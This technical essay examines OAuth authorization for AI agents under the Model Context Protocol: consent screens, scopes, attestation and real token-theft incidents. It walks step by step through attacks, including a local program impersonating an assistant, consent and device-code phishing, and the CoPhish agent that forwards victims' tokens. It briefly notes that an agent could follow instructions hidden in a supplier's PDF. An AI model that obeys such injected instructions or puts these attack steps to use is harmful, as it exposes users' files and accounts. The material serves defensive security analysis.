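Auth0, which sells sign-in services, said the November 2025 change established that "if you trust the domain, you can trust the client." This is roughly right for an agent that runs on a web server and receives its codes at an HTTPS address on the same domain. An impostor could present the agent's client ID, but the code would still go to the agent.

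The assistant on the user's laptop receives its authorization codes at `127.0.0.1`, usually called `localhost`, an address that always refers to the machine using it. Any program on the laptop can listen on this address, including a free PDF tool that the user installed without knowing it was malicious.

1. The tool starts listening on a local port.
2. It opens her browser at `login.storage.example`, using the assistant's metadata address as the client ID and a PKCE challenge of its own.
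3. The storage company fetches the genuine file from `assistant.example`, and every check passes. The consent page names the assistant and its real domain.
4. She approves, and her browser delivers the code to the tool, which redeems it with its own verifier.

Carleton and Parecki describe an impostor that takes over the port the real client uses. A pre-release text of the July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification warned that an impostor could use any local port. That fits the draft's rule for local redirect URIs, which lets the port differ from the registered one because desktop programs often receive a random port when they start.

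Per-client consent doesn't prevent this attack. The storage company looks up consent by user and client ID, and the tool presents the same client ID as the assistant. If the company skips the consent page for clients the user has already approved, the tool gets its token without her seeing anything.

The attacker must first get a program onto the user's machine, so the Model Context Protocol maintainers rate the attack as harder than luring someone to a malicious link. A program with that much access might steal the assistant's stored tokens instead. Impersonation helps the attacker most when the operating system stops programs from reading each other's data, or when the assistant doesn't yet have a useful token.

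### Hostnames and warnings

The Model Context Protocol requires authorization servers to clearly display the redirect URI's hostname. Parecki and Smith recommend showing the client ID's hostname too. They also let a server withhold names and logos until someone has reviewed them, so an unreviewed client would appear only as `leases.example`. If the server shows a logo, it has to fetch the image and serve its own copy, so the client can't swap in a different one later.

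Hostnames help users spot an attacker who uses an obviously unrelated domain, but they are less useful when the attacker registers `assistant-login.example` and publishes a convincing document there. They don't help in the attack with the PDF tool, because the page shows `assistant.example` and `127.0.0.1`, exactly as it would for the real assistant.

MCP also recommends an extra warning when a client has only local redirect URIs. The warning is accurate, but it also appears for every honest desktop assistant that works this way, so users will probably learn to click through it. It's most useful when it reminds users to check whether they just tried to connect something. If the consent page appeared while they were editing a PDF, they have reason to refuse.

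An authorization server can also base warnings on a domain's history. The draft suggests showing an extra warning screen to the first 100 users who authorize a client, or when the client's domain was registered recently. This would slow down attackers who set up a new domain for each campaign, but a patient attacker could approve the client from 100 accounts of his own or buy an older domain. Honest developers' new clients would also trigger the warnings.

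### Attestation

*Attestation* is cryptographic evidence about the software that is running. It is the only one of these measures that addresses the third claim directly. On a phone, it can work like this:

1. The app asks the operating system for signed evidence that it is a genuine copy. Apple's DeviceCheck and Google's Play Integrity are services of this kind.
2. It sends that evidence to a server run by the app's developer.
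3. The developer's server checks the evidence and signs a short-lived statement for the app.
4. The app includes the statement when it redeems its authorization code.
5. The authorization server verifies the signature with the public key listed in the client's metadata document.

Another app could present the same client ID and might intercept a code, but it couldn't exchange the code for a token without the signed statement. As a further safeguard, a phone app can claim an HTTPS redirect address on its developer's domain. Parecki explains that desktop systems currently provide neither attestation services nor claimed HTTPS addresses, and calls desktop apps the hardest case.

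The developer of a desktop app can still run a signing server that decides whom to trust in some other way, such as by asking the user to sign in to her account with the assistant's maker. This makes an attack harder, but Carleton and Parecki acknowledge that an attacker could pass requests through to the genuine signing server. If the PDF tool can get that server to sign for it, the storage company receives a valid signature. A short lifetime limits how long a stolen statement is useful, but doesn't stop the tool from requesting another.

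Attestation is optional in MCP, and it only works if both sides support it. A client built to connect to any service may offer both a signing key and `none`, and if the service can't verify signatures, the client connects as an ordinary public client. Attestation also identifies only the software, so it doesn't stop a genuine, unmodified assistant from following instructions hidden in a supplier's PDF, or an honestly labelled client from misleading the person who approves it.

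### Open acceptance or a list of trusted domains

Carleton and Parecki designed metadata documents for two kinds of server. An "open" server accepts any client with a valid HTTPS address, while a "protected" server accepts only clients or domains on a list. The client behaves the same way in both cases.

The argument for open acceptance is that MCP's value comes from connecting arbitrary clients and servers. If the storage company accepted only assistants from five large firms, the user couldn't connect one written by a small developer or one she wrote herself. The company might also favor its own products or commercial partners, and an excluded developer would have no obvious place to appeal. There are far more MCP servers than clients, so a new client could need approval from hundreds of server operators before it was much use.

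The argument for a list of approved clients is that users are poorly placed to investigate unfamiliar developers, while an employer can check a developer's contract, security record and data practices once for everyone. Dynamic registration made such a list impractical because the client ID didn't exist until an employee's program registered. With metadata documents, an administrator can approve `https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json` in advance and block all other clients, without asking the developer to change anything.

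A list does not establish the third claim. Once `assistant.example` is on the list, the PDF tool can present the assistant's document and be treated as approved. If the company shows fewer warnings for listed clients, it will show fewer for the PDF tool too. A company that relies on a list for desktop agents also needs attestation or control over what employees install.

The two policies also differ in who is harmed by a mistake and who can be blamed for it. When an open server accepts a malicious client, the user's files are exposed, and she made the final decision even though the company running the server knew more about the domain than she did. When the operator of a list admits a malicious client, users still lose their data, but the operator can't reasonably blame them for trusting a client it had vetted. When a list wrongly excludes an honest client, the user and the developer are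 harmed, and the operator may never notice. List operators therefore have a reason to exclude too many clients, while companies that run open servers have a reason to treat the user's click as sufficient approval.

Parecki proposes a middle course, in which a service asks for extra confirmation when it first sees a domain and asks for less as users approve the client without trouble. This seems better than either extreme for a public storage service, provided that complaints and signs of abuse count for more than approvals. Approvals are weak evidence of honesty, since everyone who gave the fake Google Docs app access to their account approved it too. A list of allowed clients is easier to defend for a law firm's contracts, because one bad client could expose many people who never saw the consent page.

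## What the consent screen tells the person who approves

A public storage service that accepts unfamiliar clients leaves the final decision about each connection to the user. Her approval protects her only if she knows what she is approving. We can treat her consent as informed when six conditions hold.

| Condition | What must be true | How it could fail in the lease example |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | She began the request, for a purpose of her own | She followed a link in a stranger's message |
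| Recipient | She knows who will hold the access | The page names "Assistant", but the client is the attacker's |
| Permission | She knows what the client will be able to do | She thinks of one lease, and the scope covers every file |
| Destination | She knows where the client will send her data | She doesn't know that another company runs the assistant's language model |
| Duration | She knows how long the access lasts | She expects it to end when she has her summary |
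| Refusal | She can say no, or agree to less, without losing the whole service | The assistant won't start until she connects her account |

OAuth's messages don't show whether any of these conditions held. After the user clicks "Allow", the client receives the same kind of code whether she read every line or took the page for a routine security check.

When a user signs in and clicks to approve a client, the storage company can verify her identity and log the click, but it can only infer that she consents to the client. That inference is weak if someone else has told her what the click is for.

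### Why a second factor does not stop consent phishing

*Consent phishing* means deceiving a person into approving a malicious client on a genuine consent screen, as the fake Google Docs application did in 2017. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026), a public notice dated 1 September, describes attacks that have been going on since late 2025. The attackers contact prominent people, their relatives and their acquaintances on a messaging application, posing as government officials, journalists or other public figures. The attack works like this:

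1. The attacker registers an application with a legitimate provider. He may name it after something harmless, such as a storage or identity verification service.
2. He sets it up to request broad permissions, including reading and writing files and email.
3. He sends the victim a link and asks them to review a draft article or a document.
4. The victim signs in on the provider's genuine page. The attacker never sees the password.
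5. The provider asks whether to grant the permissions. If the victim clicks "Allow", the attacker's application can read the account.

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. It stops an attacker who has stolen a password and tries to sign in as the victim. In consent phishing, the victim signs in at step 4 with both factors, and the check succeeds because the victim owns the account. The attacker receives the token after step 5 and never has to sign in. A stronger second factor would not help, since it would also correctly confirm that the right person is on the right site. Changing the password doesn't end this access, so the FBI tells victims to remove the application in their security settings.

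The attacker began the request, so the origin condition fails. The recipient condition fails too if the application's name is misleading. The permission list may be accurate, although it includes far more access than opening one document requires.

The notice says that attackers gained access to accounts but gives no number of victims. According to CyberScoop, officials did not describe the attackers' objectives or origins. The notice therefore shows that attackers use this technique against real targets, but not how common it is. The FBI advises people to verify the sender independently and to authorize only trusted applications. Verifying the sender is useful because it checks where the request came from. Authorizing only trusted applications is hard when the attacker has chosen a name that people trust.

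### Entering a code for someone else's device

OAuth has a separate flow for devices that are awkward to type on, such as televisions and printers. The device displays a short code. The user opens the provider's page on a phone or laptop, enters the code, signs in and approves, and the device receives its tokens. In *device-code phishing*, an attacker takes the place of the device, requesting a code and persuading the victim to enter it.

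The security company Huntress traced a wave of these attacks in March 2026. Victims received emails about construction bids, documents to sign or missed voicemails, varied enough to get past email filters. The links often passed through several redirects, some run by email security companies, before reaching a page with a code and a "Continue to Microsoft" button. The button opened Microsoft's real device sign-in page in a pop-up. The victim entered the code, then a password, then a second factor if the account required one. The attacker collected an access token and a refresh token that could last up to 90 days. The security site WeLiveSecurity points out that attackers who use this method don't need a convincing fake login page.

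Huntress later attributed the attacks to EvilTokens, a phishing service that criminals buy through Telegram. It offers branded capture pages, bulk email tools, 24-hour support, and AI features for tailoring messages and searching stolen mailboxes for material useful in wire fraud. Help Net Security's *EvilTokens ramps up device code phishing targeting Microsoft 365 users* (2026) cites the security firm Sekoia, which considered EvilTokens the only kit to combine built-in device-code phishing with tools for taking over accounts. The FBI's *Kali365 Phishing-as-a-Service Kit Hijacks Microsoft 365 Access Tokens* (2026) describes a later kit, first seen in April, that uses the same method.

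The campaign is often said to have affected more than 340 organizations in five weeks, as in a partner article in The Hacker News that promotes the security vendor Reco. Huntress's table lists 344 affected organizations in five countries between 2 and 19 March, which is under three weeks. Jamie Levy of Huntress gave a shorter period, 16 days, on a podcast by Microsoft Threat Intelligence (2026). The five-week figure may come from the time between EvilTokens' first public post on 16 February and Huntress's update on 23 March.

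Huntress reported about 350 compromises over two weeks and another 113 attempts that it blocked. The victims included law firms, hospitals, local governments and 26 construction businesses. Huntress can only count attacks on the organizations it monitors, so the total was probably higher.

Three conditions clearly fail here. The attacker began the request, while the victim thought they were opening a shared file. The victim couldn't tell who would receive the access, because the code includes no name or address, and this flow has no redirect URI that would show a hostname that might look suspicious. The victim expected to read a document someone had sent, but according to The Hacker News, the tokens gave access to the victim's own mailbox, drive, calendar and contacts. In Huntress's account, the victim completes an authentication, and the service treats it as permission for the attacker's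 device.

### A malicious client behind a Microsoft address

Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets customers build chat agents and can host them at a Microsoft web address. Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025) shows how an attacker could use such an agent to send users to a malicious OAuth client.

1. The attacker builds an agent and sets its "Login" button to open the consent page for a client that he has registered.
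2. He sends the victim a link to the agent at `copilotstudio.microsoft.com`. The page resembles Microsoft's own Copilot.
3. The victim clicks "Login", reaches Microsoft's genuine consent page and approves the client.
4. A Microsoft service displays a numeric code, which the victim enters in the chat to finish signing in. The agent receives the victim's token.
5. A step that the attacker added to the agent's sign-in process sends the token to his server. The victim can carry on chatting and sees no sign of it.

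The token travels from Microsoft's servers to the attacker, so the victim's own web traffic shows no connection to him.

The consent page works as intended. In one of Datadog's scenarios, it lists access to email and OneNote, so a careful reader would know what the client could do. But that reader would wrongly think Microsoft was receiving the access, because everything before the page suggested it, and would not know that the token would be sent to another server. CoPhish therefore mainly violates the recipient and destination conditions. Whether it violates the origin condition is less clear, because the victim does click "Login", but only after following the attacker's link to the attacker's agent.

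Datadog Security Labs carried out the attack on a test account and reported no victims. SC Media's *Microsoft Copilot Studio agents exploited in new phishing campaign* calls it a campaign, which Datadog's post does not support. Still, the lack of reported victims is only weak evidence that nobody has used the technique. In a follow-up, Datadog found that Copilot Studio did not consistently log two of the four kinds of event Datadog had previously reported to Microsoft, so a defender might not see that someone had altered an agent.

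### What people understand when researchers ask them

Researchers studied permission screens long before agents used them. *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (2021) cites an earlier survey in which 80% of Android users wanted to refuse at least one permission. If a screen offers only "Allow" and "Cancel", these people may have to give up the application to refuse one permission.

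The most direct recent measurement comes from *OAuthHub* (2026), which presents a system that filters a person's data on their own device before an application receives it. The study recruited 100 people in the United States and excluded four who failed an attention check. Each participant considered three applications and, for each, saw either the ordinary OAuth request or a narrower one made possible by the filter. They answered a question about what the application could access, then rated how likely they were to agree.

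| Application | Understood the ordinary request | Understood the narrower request | Fall in the share leaning towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | 97% | 97% | 72% |
| Uber | 94% | 87% | 56% |
| Notability | 91% | 96% | 78% |

These comprehension rates are high, and in every scenario over 40% of participants leaned towards refusing the ordinary request. One said that Uber did not need all of his emails and that he would rather share a separate folder of travel information. But the researchers had drawn attention to the permissions by asking about them, and participants were not rushing to join a meeting, as a real user might be. The researchers warn that people may act differently in real use. The questions also tested only the permission condition, so someone could answer all of them correctly and still approve an attacker's client named Zoom.

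When the permission goes to an agent, the person approving it also needs some idea of how the agent will use it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that even experienced users may overestimate how well they know this. In the survey, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood their agents' behavior, 24.3% said partially and 0.9% said not at all. Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. The two groups answered in different settings, so the gap doesn't measure overconfidence exactly, but the paper notes that people usually overestimate their understanding.

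People's answers also depend on what the data is for. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), participants made 20 decisions about what a personal assistant could share, and five of the requests included data the task did not need. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which summarizes the study, gives the sample as 203 people in the United States and reports that the same person would share their location with one application but not another. Few requests got the same answer from everyone. A line such as "View your files" leaves out the purpose, which is part of what people use to decide.

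### Rewriting a vague consent screen

Suppose the storage company currently shows the user this page when her assistant asks for `files:read`:

```
Connect to Assistant

To give you a better experience, Assistant would like to:
  - View your files
  - Access files when you're not present

By continuing, you accept the terms of service.

[Cancel]   [Continue]
```

The company could change it line by line.

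| Current text | New text | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Connect to Assistant | Did you just try to connect a program to your files? If a message or a web page sent you here, choose "Don't allow". | Only she knows how the request began. |
| (the name alone) | The program calls itself "Assistant" and comes from assistant.example. We have not reviewed it. | Anyone can choose the name, so the page separates it from the domain that the company has checked. |
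| To give you a better experience | Reason given by the program: "Summarize contracts". It could also use this access for other tasks. | She can compare the reason with what she asked for, without taking it for a limit. |
| View your files | It can open and copy all 1,240 files in your account, including files that others share with you. It can't change or delete them. | "View" suggests looking at one file, and the number shows how far the permission reaches. |
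| (nothing about destination) | The program says it sends text from your files to its servers at assistant.example. We can't check this. | The storage company can't follow the data after the assistant has read it. |
| Access files when you're not present | This access lasts until 1 December 2026, even when you are away. A new password won't end it. You can remove it under "Connected programs". | The old line doesn't tell her when the access ends or how to end it herself. |
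| By continuing, you accept the terms of service. | If you refuse, your storage account stays as it is. You can still give the program single files yourself. | She needs to know what refusing costs her, and the terms belong on another page. |
| [Cancel] [Continue] | [Don't allow] [Allow it to read my files] | "Continue" could be the next step of a sign-in. The new label names the decision. |

The storage company can take the number of files, the permission and the end date from its own records. The reason and the destination come from the client, so the page presents them as claims. A malicious client can lie about both, and if the page stated them as fact, the company would appear to vouch for the lie. The page also has to describe the scope's limits accurately. If `files:read` allowed a client to create public links to files, the line about changes and deletion would leave out the most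 important risk.

According to an article in The Hacker News, consent wording like the old line about access while the user is away means that the app gets a long-lived token, which few users would guess. "Read your mail" has a similar problem, because it covers every message, attachment and shared thread the user can reach.

No study has tested this version, and it's much longer than the old one. If the company can keep only a few lines, it should keep the opening question, since the attacker started the request in both the FBI's cases and the EvilTokens campaign. The question contradicts what the attacker told the victim, because someone who came to review a draft article hasn't tried to connect a program to anything.

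The device flow needs a different opening, such as "Another device is asking for access to your account. Enter a code only if you can see it on a device you are setting up." Huntress recommends teaching users that a device code can be dangerous even on Microsoft's genuine page, and a warning beside the input box would reach people who never took that training.

### Requests to block before anyone sees them

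Better wording may not help if people don't want to make the decision at all. A user who opens her assistant to get a summary of some contracts has to get past the consent screen first, and the quickest way to do that is to agree.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives the objection some support. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Every action's description used plain language and stated the data, recipient or amount involved. Participants who decided on each action separately still approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the task, and 12 of 34 let the agent read private messages it did not need.

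Another group in Yan's study could set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unneeded actions when the agent asked.

Yan's participants were asked to approve single actions in a simulation, not to connect an account, and they had no real messages to lose. Some approvals may also have been sensible, since a traveler might want the $12 insurance that the agent offered to add. Still, the result suggests that a clear description isn't enough to make people refuse what they didn't ask for.

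The *OAuthHub* results are consistent with this. In the Zoom scenario, 97% of people understood the request under either interface, but the share leaning towards refusal fell from 42.5% to 12.0% when the request was narrower. Since comprehension didn't differ, the drop came from how much the application asked for.

The best reply to the objection is to keep some requests from reaching the screen. The device code flow is a good candidate for blocking because most office workers never need to connect a television to their work account. In its notice on Kali365, the FBI advises organizations to find out who uses the flow and block it for everyone else. Attackers then can't trick the blocked workers into completing it.

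Microsoft has applied the same idea to broad permissions. According to Datadog, its default policy since July 2025 has stopped ordinary users from giving a client access to all their files or SharePoint sites without an administrator's consent. When Datadog published its post, users could still grant some internal applications access to email, chat and calendars, but Microsoft had announced a further change for late October 2025 that would block most of these grants. Certain administrators remained exempt and could approve any of these permissions for any application, which makes them worthwhile targets for attackers.

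Blocking a type of request works better than blocking its source. Huntress stopped the March attacks by blocking sign-ins from Railway, the hosting company whose servers the attackers were using, though some customers objected that they hadn't been asked first. Huntress' *Microsoft 365 Device Code Phishing is Still Evolving* describes a second wave from a different network, BL Networks. A rule against the device code flow would have covered both waves.

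Blocking hurts honest developers and people with unusual needs, so it suits requests that are rarely legitimate or that do severe damage when they aren't. Blocking rules can't determine whether this user wants an honest assistant to read her contracts, because that depends on what the contracts contain and how much she wants the summary. The storage company could refuse any client from a day-old domain that asks for every file in an account, and show the consent screen only for requests that a well-informed user might reasonably approve.

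## How much a grant allows, how long it lasts and how it ends

The rewritten consent page showed the user that the assistant could open all 1,240 of her files until 1 December 2026. She wanted a summary of the contracts in one folder of 38 files, and she expected it that afternoon. The assistant now has far more access than the task needs, and anyone who steals its tokens will have the same access.

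A grant has three dimensions: the operations it allows, the resources it covers and the time it lasts. If we call these *O*, *R* and *T*, the storage company should carry out operation *o* on resource *r* at time *t* only if

*o* ∈ *O*, *r* ∈ *R* and *t* ∈ *T*.

The scope `files:read` limits only *O*. *R* is still everything in the account, and the scope sets no time limit, so *T* depends on how long the authorization server keeps renewing the assistant's tokens. A service could define a scope for each folder, since a scope is a string whose meaning the service decides. But it would need a new scope whenever a user created a folder, and an assistant new to the service would have no way to guess the names.

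### Naming a folder, an amount or a recipient

OAuth has a more flexible way to limit *R*. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a parameter called `authorization_details`, which a client can send wherever it could send a scope. It contains a structured description of the access that the client wants. For the contracts, it could look like this:

```
"authorization_details": [
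  {
    "type":      "https://storage.example/files",
    "locations": ["https://mcp.storage.example"],
    "permissions": [
      { "path": "/contracts",           "access": ["read"] },
      { "path": "/contracts/lease.pdf", "access": ["read", "write"] }
    ]
  }
]
```

This grant lets the assistant read the 38 contracts and change one of them. A hidden instruction in a supplier's PDF can't make it open `salaries.xlsx` in another folder, but could still lead it to send a contract to the wrong person.

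The same parameter can describe a payment. In one of Lodderstedt and colleagues' examples, the client asks to transfer 123.50 euros to a particular bank account belonging to "Merchant A". A grant that specific comes close to approving a single operation.

The client can ask for access to "some accounts" without knowing in advance which ones. The user chooses them on the consent page, and the client receives a token that lists her choices. The storage company could let her pick the folder the same way, and could add an end date at that point.

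Developers can still ask for too much by accident. When a request lists several actions and several kinds of data in one object, the client gets every combination. A client that needs to read contacts and write photos has to send two objects, because a single object with both actions and both kinds of data would also let it change the contacts.

The main obstacle is that each service defines its own format. The fields under `permissions` are specific to the storage company, and the standard requires an authorization server to reject any request with a type or field it doesn't recognize. Zehavi (2026), in the working draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, notes that clients currently depend on prior agreements to learn these formats. That works between a bank and its partners, but not for an assistant connecting to a service for the first time. Zehavi proposes that servers publish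 their formats, and that a resource server that refuses a request return the authorization details the client should have requested.

The core list of standards in the July 2026 Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification doesn't include rich authorization requests. Servers may not support them, so an MCP client has to limit its access mainly through scopes.

### Asking for more when an operation needs it

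*Step-up authorization* means asking for further scopes only when an operation first needs them. In MCP, it starts with a 403 response, like the one that required `files:write` before the assistant could correct the dates. The response labels the error `insufficient_scope` and repeats the address of the server's metadata, which the assistant can use to find the authorization server again. After the user approves, the assistant retries the operation with the new token. Model Context Protocol advises clients to give up after a few attempts. If an operation needs several scopes, the server should list them all in one challenge so that the user goes through the browser only once.

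The challenge covers only permissions, not how recently the user signed in. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, notes that MCP's list of standards leaves out the one that lets a service require a fresh sign-in. If the user's browser is still signed in, someone else who sits down at her unlocked laptop may be able to approve `files:write` without proving who they are.

The assistant also has to decide what to do with the scopes it already has. If it requests only `files:write`, the new token may not let it read files. Its next attempt to read one fails, it requests `files:read` alone, and it loses the permission to write. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a client that fell into this endless loop. At the time, the specification did not tell clients whether to merge the old and new scopes or replace one with the other. The July 2026 revision tells them to merge. If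 *S* is the set a client has requested so far and *C* is the set in the latest challenge, the client should next request

*S* ∪ *C*.

This ends the loop, but it also means that the set never gets smaller.

### Six small requests and one broad token

Suppose the user gives her assistant six tasks over a month. The scopes below are invented. The assistant receives the first challenge in a 401 response when it connects, and the other five in 403 responses.

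| Task | Scope in the challenge | Scopes requested | What a thief with the newest token could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize the contracts | `files:read` | 1 | Copy every file |
| Correct some dates | `files:write` | 2 | Change any file |
| Find the landlord's address | `contacts:read` | 3 | Copy the address book |
| Send the landlord a link to the lease | `links:create` | 4 | Publish any file on the web |
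| See whether the landlord opened it | `activity:read` | 5 | Watch whether anyone notices |
| Remove duplicate drafts | `files:delete` | 6 | Delete every file |

Each request was reasonable and added one permission. By the end, the assistant has a token with the same six permissions it would have received by asking for them all on the first day. If the authorization server shows only the new permission each time, the user never sees a page showing that one program can read, publish and delete all her files. The server should show the full set of permissions with each request and mark the new one.

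Step-up authorization protects a user who stops after the first task, since her assistant never gets the other five scopes, but it protects her less the more she uses the assistant. The number of scopes is also a poor measure of risk, because a service can define a single `admin` scope that covers everything in the table.

When a client merges scopes, it can end up asking again for one the user has refused. Under the Model Context Protocol's step-up instructions, clients add the challenged scopes to those they previously *requested*, while an earlier passage in the same specification refers to scopes previously *granted*. If the user refuses `links:create` in the fourth task, a client that follows the step-up instructions literally will ask for it again in the fifth, along with `activity:read`. The protocol's security guidance recommends that clients remember recent refusals, which would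 prevent this if they also leave the refused scopes out of later requests.

Servers can make scopes accumulate faster. The guidance allows a server to request only the scopes the current operation needs, to add related scopes that people often use together, or to add scopes the client will probably need soon. It recommends adding the related scopes, to interrupt the user less often. In the table, a server that treated writing and deleting as related would have given the assistant `files:delete` when the assistant corrected the dates.

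A client can request an access token with fewer scopes than the user granted. Before each task, the assistant can use its refresh token to get an access token for `files:read` alone, so a thief who copies that access token from a log can only read files. The user's grant still covers all six scopes, though, and a thief who gets the refresh token can use them all.

*OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026) proposes the opposite approach. In this draft, which was due to expire in August 2026, each tool lists the scopes it needs, and the agent plans its whole task, adds up the scopes and asks once. Jia and Peng argue that repeated prompts wear users out and that a missing permission can stop a task halfway. The user also sees the full combination before agreeing, but has to judge a longer list, and Jia and Peng acknowledge that people may approve one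 without understanding it. The agent would also keep the permissions for its first step through to its last. To prevent this, they propose exchanging the token for a narrower one after each step and revoking everything when the task ends. Asking once suits a task that the agent can plan in advance, such as reading a document, editing it and adding a date to a calendar, but not a month of unrelated requests, because the agent can't know at the start that the user will later want to delete drafts.

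### When the server does not say which scopes it needs

If an MCP server's first refusal doesn't include any scopes, the client follows MCP's fallback rule and requests every scope listed under `scopes_supported` in the server's metadata. The assistant in the table would then request all six scopes to summarize the contracts.

The protocol's security guidance still includes a reason, since removed from the specification, for clients to request every scope. General-purpose clients usually know too little about a service to choose among its scopes. If they request all of them, the authorization server and the user can decide what to allow, which the guidance describes as "minimizing user friction while following the principle of least privilege."

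Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires, which is hard to reconcile with requesting every scope. The same document's main example of poor scope design is a stolen token with broad scopes, which the client had received because the server listed every scope and the client requested them all. Even if the consent page lets the user untick individual permissions, she probably knows less than the assistant's developers about which ones a summary needs.

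Under the specification, `scopes_supported` should contain only the minimum scopes for basic functions. If every server followed this, the fallback would do little harm. However, the field's name suggests a full list, and the guidance includes publishing every possible scope among common mistakes. Servers that trigger the fallback have already ignored the recommendation to name the scopes, so we shouldn't expect them to be unusually careful about this one.

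A client could instead request no specific scopes and wait for a 403 challenge that lists the missing ones. This would be safer with a well-built server, but a server that names no scopes in its first refusal may name none later either, and the assistant would be unable to proceed. The fallback keeps poorly built servers usable, but their users end up authorizing broad tokens. A host could narrow those tokens by showing the user the list of scopes and letting her choose from it before opening the browser.

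### Vercel and Context.ai

In April 2026, an attacker got into Vercel, a hosting company for web applications, through an old grant to an AI tool. The two companies involved have each published an account of the attack.

Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), dated 19 April, describes AI Office Suite, a product released in June 2025 whose AI agents built documents and presentations and, if users let them, acted in other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. In March 2026, Context.ai found and stopped an intruder in its Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment, the rented servers that ran the product. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer and shut the environment down. In April, it learned, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens and appeared to have used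 one to access Vercel's Google Workspace, the company's email and document accounts.

Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached Vercel's internal systems and read customers' environment variables. These are settings that a program loads when it starts, and they often include passwords and keys for other services. Customers can mark a variable as "sensitive" to keep anyone from reading it back. The exposed variables were those that customers had not marked, and according to Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), new variables were unmarked by default.

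Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers and later found a few more accounts. It found no tampering with the software packages it publishes, and closed the incident on 16 October. It also published the client ID of Context.ai's application so other companies could search for it in their Google accounts. Vercel thought the theft might affect hundreds of the tool's users in many organizations.

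Several points remain unclear or disputed:

- *What "Allow All" covered.* Neither company lists the scopes. Averlon, a security company, quotes Context.ai as saying that the employee allowed all the permissions "requested", which would mean everything the application asked for and not everything Google offers.
- *How a token led to an account takeover.* A token for reading mail doesn't normally let its holder sign in as the user. The attacker might have found passwords or reset links in the mail, but neither company says so. Trend Micro notes that Vercel has not disclosed how he moved from the Google account to its internal systems either.
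- *Who could have prevented the grant.* Context.ai writes that Vercel's own settings appear to have allowed an employee to grant such broad permissions. Vercel traces the incident to the compromise of Context.ai, and its bulletin does not discuss those settings.
- *How the intruder got into Context.ai.* Trend Micro attributes it to malware on an employee's computer in February, citing other investigators. Context.ai's statement of 19 April gives no cause.
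- *When the first secrets leaked.* One Vercel customer reported that OpenAI had warned him on 10 April about a leaked key that he kept only at Vercel, nine days before Vercel's announcement. Trend Micro treats this as a single unconfirmed report.

Someone on a criminal forum also claimed to have Vercel's source code and about 580 employee records. Nobody has verified this claim, and Vercel's account of the attack doesn't depend on it.

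Context.ai says it closed its AWS environment in March but does not mention revoking its users' tokens then. Closing the environment would not have cancelled the tokens, because Google issued them and accepts them. A stolen copy keeps working after the server it came from is gone.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

A larger theft took place in August 2025. Salesloft's Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams, held tokens for its customers' accounts at Salesforce and other services. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attackers had access to Salesloft's account at GitHub, a service for storing source code, from March to June. They then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens. CyberScoop reported in September that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account.

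Google's investigators found that from 8 to 18 August, the attackers exported large amounts of Salesforce customers' data on accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). The attackers then searched the data for passwords, AWS keys and other credentials that might give access to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, two days after the last known theft. On 28 August, Google warned that the attackers had also taken tokens for other services, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

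CyberScoop quotes Google as saying the theft had "over 700 potentially impacted organizations", a figure people often repeat as the number actually affected. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed an impact, according to The Hacker News. The true number is probably between the two, since some companies may not have noticed a theft or may not have announced it.

In both incidents, users or companies had approved a real product, and attackers stole the resulting tokens from the company that ran it. Even a perfect consent screen would not have prevented either theft, because it would have named the right recipient. An agent's maker that stores tokens for many users is a valuable target, because one breach could give attackers access to all of their accounts.

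### Which measures would have helped

The following assessments are inferences from the published accounts.

| Measure | Vercel and Context.ai | Salesloft Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower grant | It might have prevented the takeover, depending on which permissions the attacker used | It would have reduced how much the attackers could export from each customer |
| Shorter duration | It would have helped only if the employee had stopped using the tool | It would have removed the tokens of inactive customers |
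| Sender-bound tokens | They would have helped if the intruder could not also get the key | The same |
| Administrator's block | It would probably have stopped the grant | It would not have helped companies that had chosen to use Drift |

The Drift theft offers some evidence for narrower grants. The stolen Salesforce tokens let the attackers query records about a customer's whole business. The attackers also used stolen tokens to read email in Google Workspace, but Larsen and colleagues report that the attackers reached only a very small number of accounts there, because each token covered one account that someone had specifically connected to Drift. They could not have opened any other account at the same company.

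Shorter grants help by removing the ones that people have forgotten. They would not have protected a company that used Drift every day, because it would have renewed its grant each time it ran out, and the attackers would have found a valid token whenever they looked. We don't know whether the Vercel employee still used AI Office Suite in March 2026, so we can't tell whether a shorter grant would have helped in that case.

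A *sender-bound token* works only with a private key. The client creates a key pair and proves to the authorization server that it holds the private key, and the server ties the token to the public key. The client then signs each request, and the resource server rejects any request whose signature doesn't match the token's public key. A token copied from a log or from network traffic is therefore useless without the private key. Jia and Peng recommend that agents use the OAuth method for this, called DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession).

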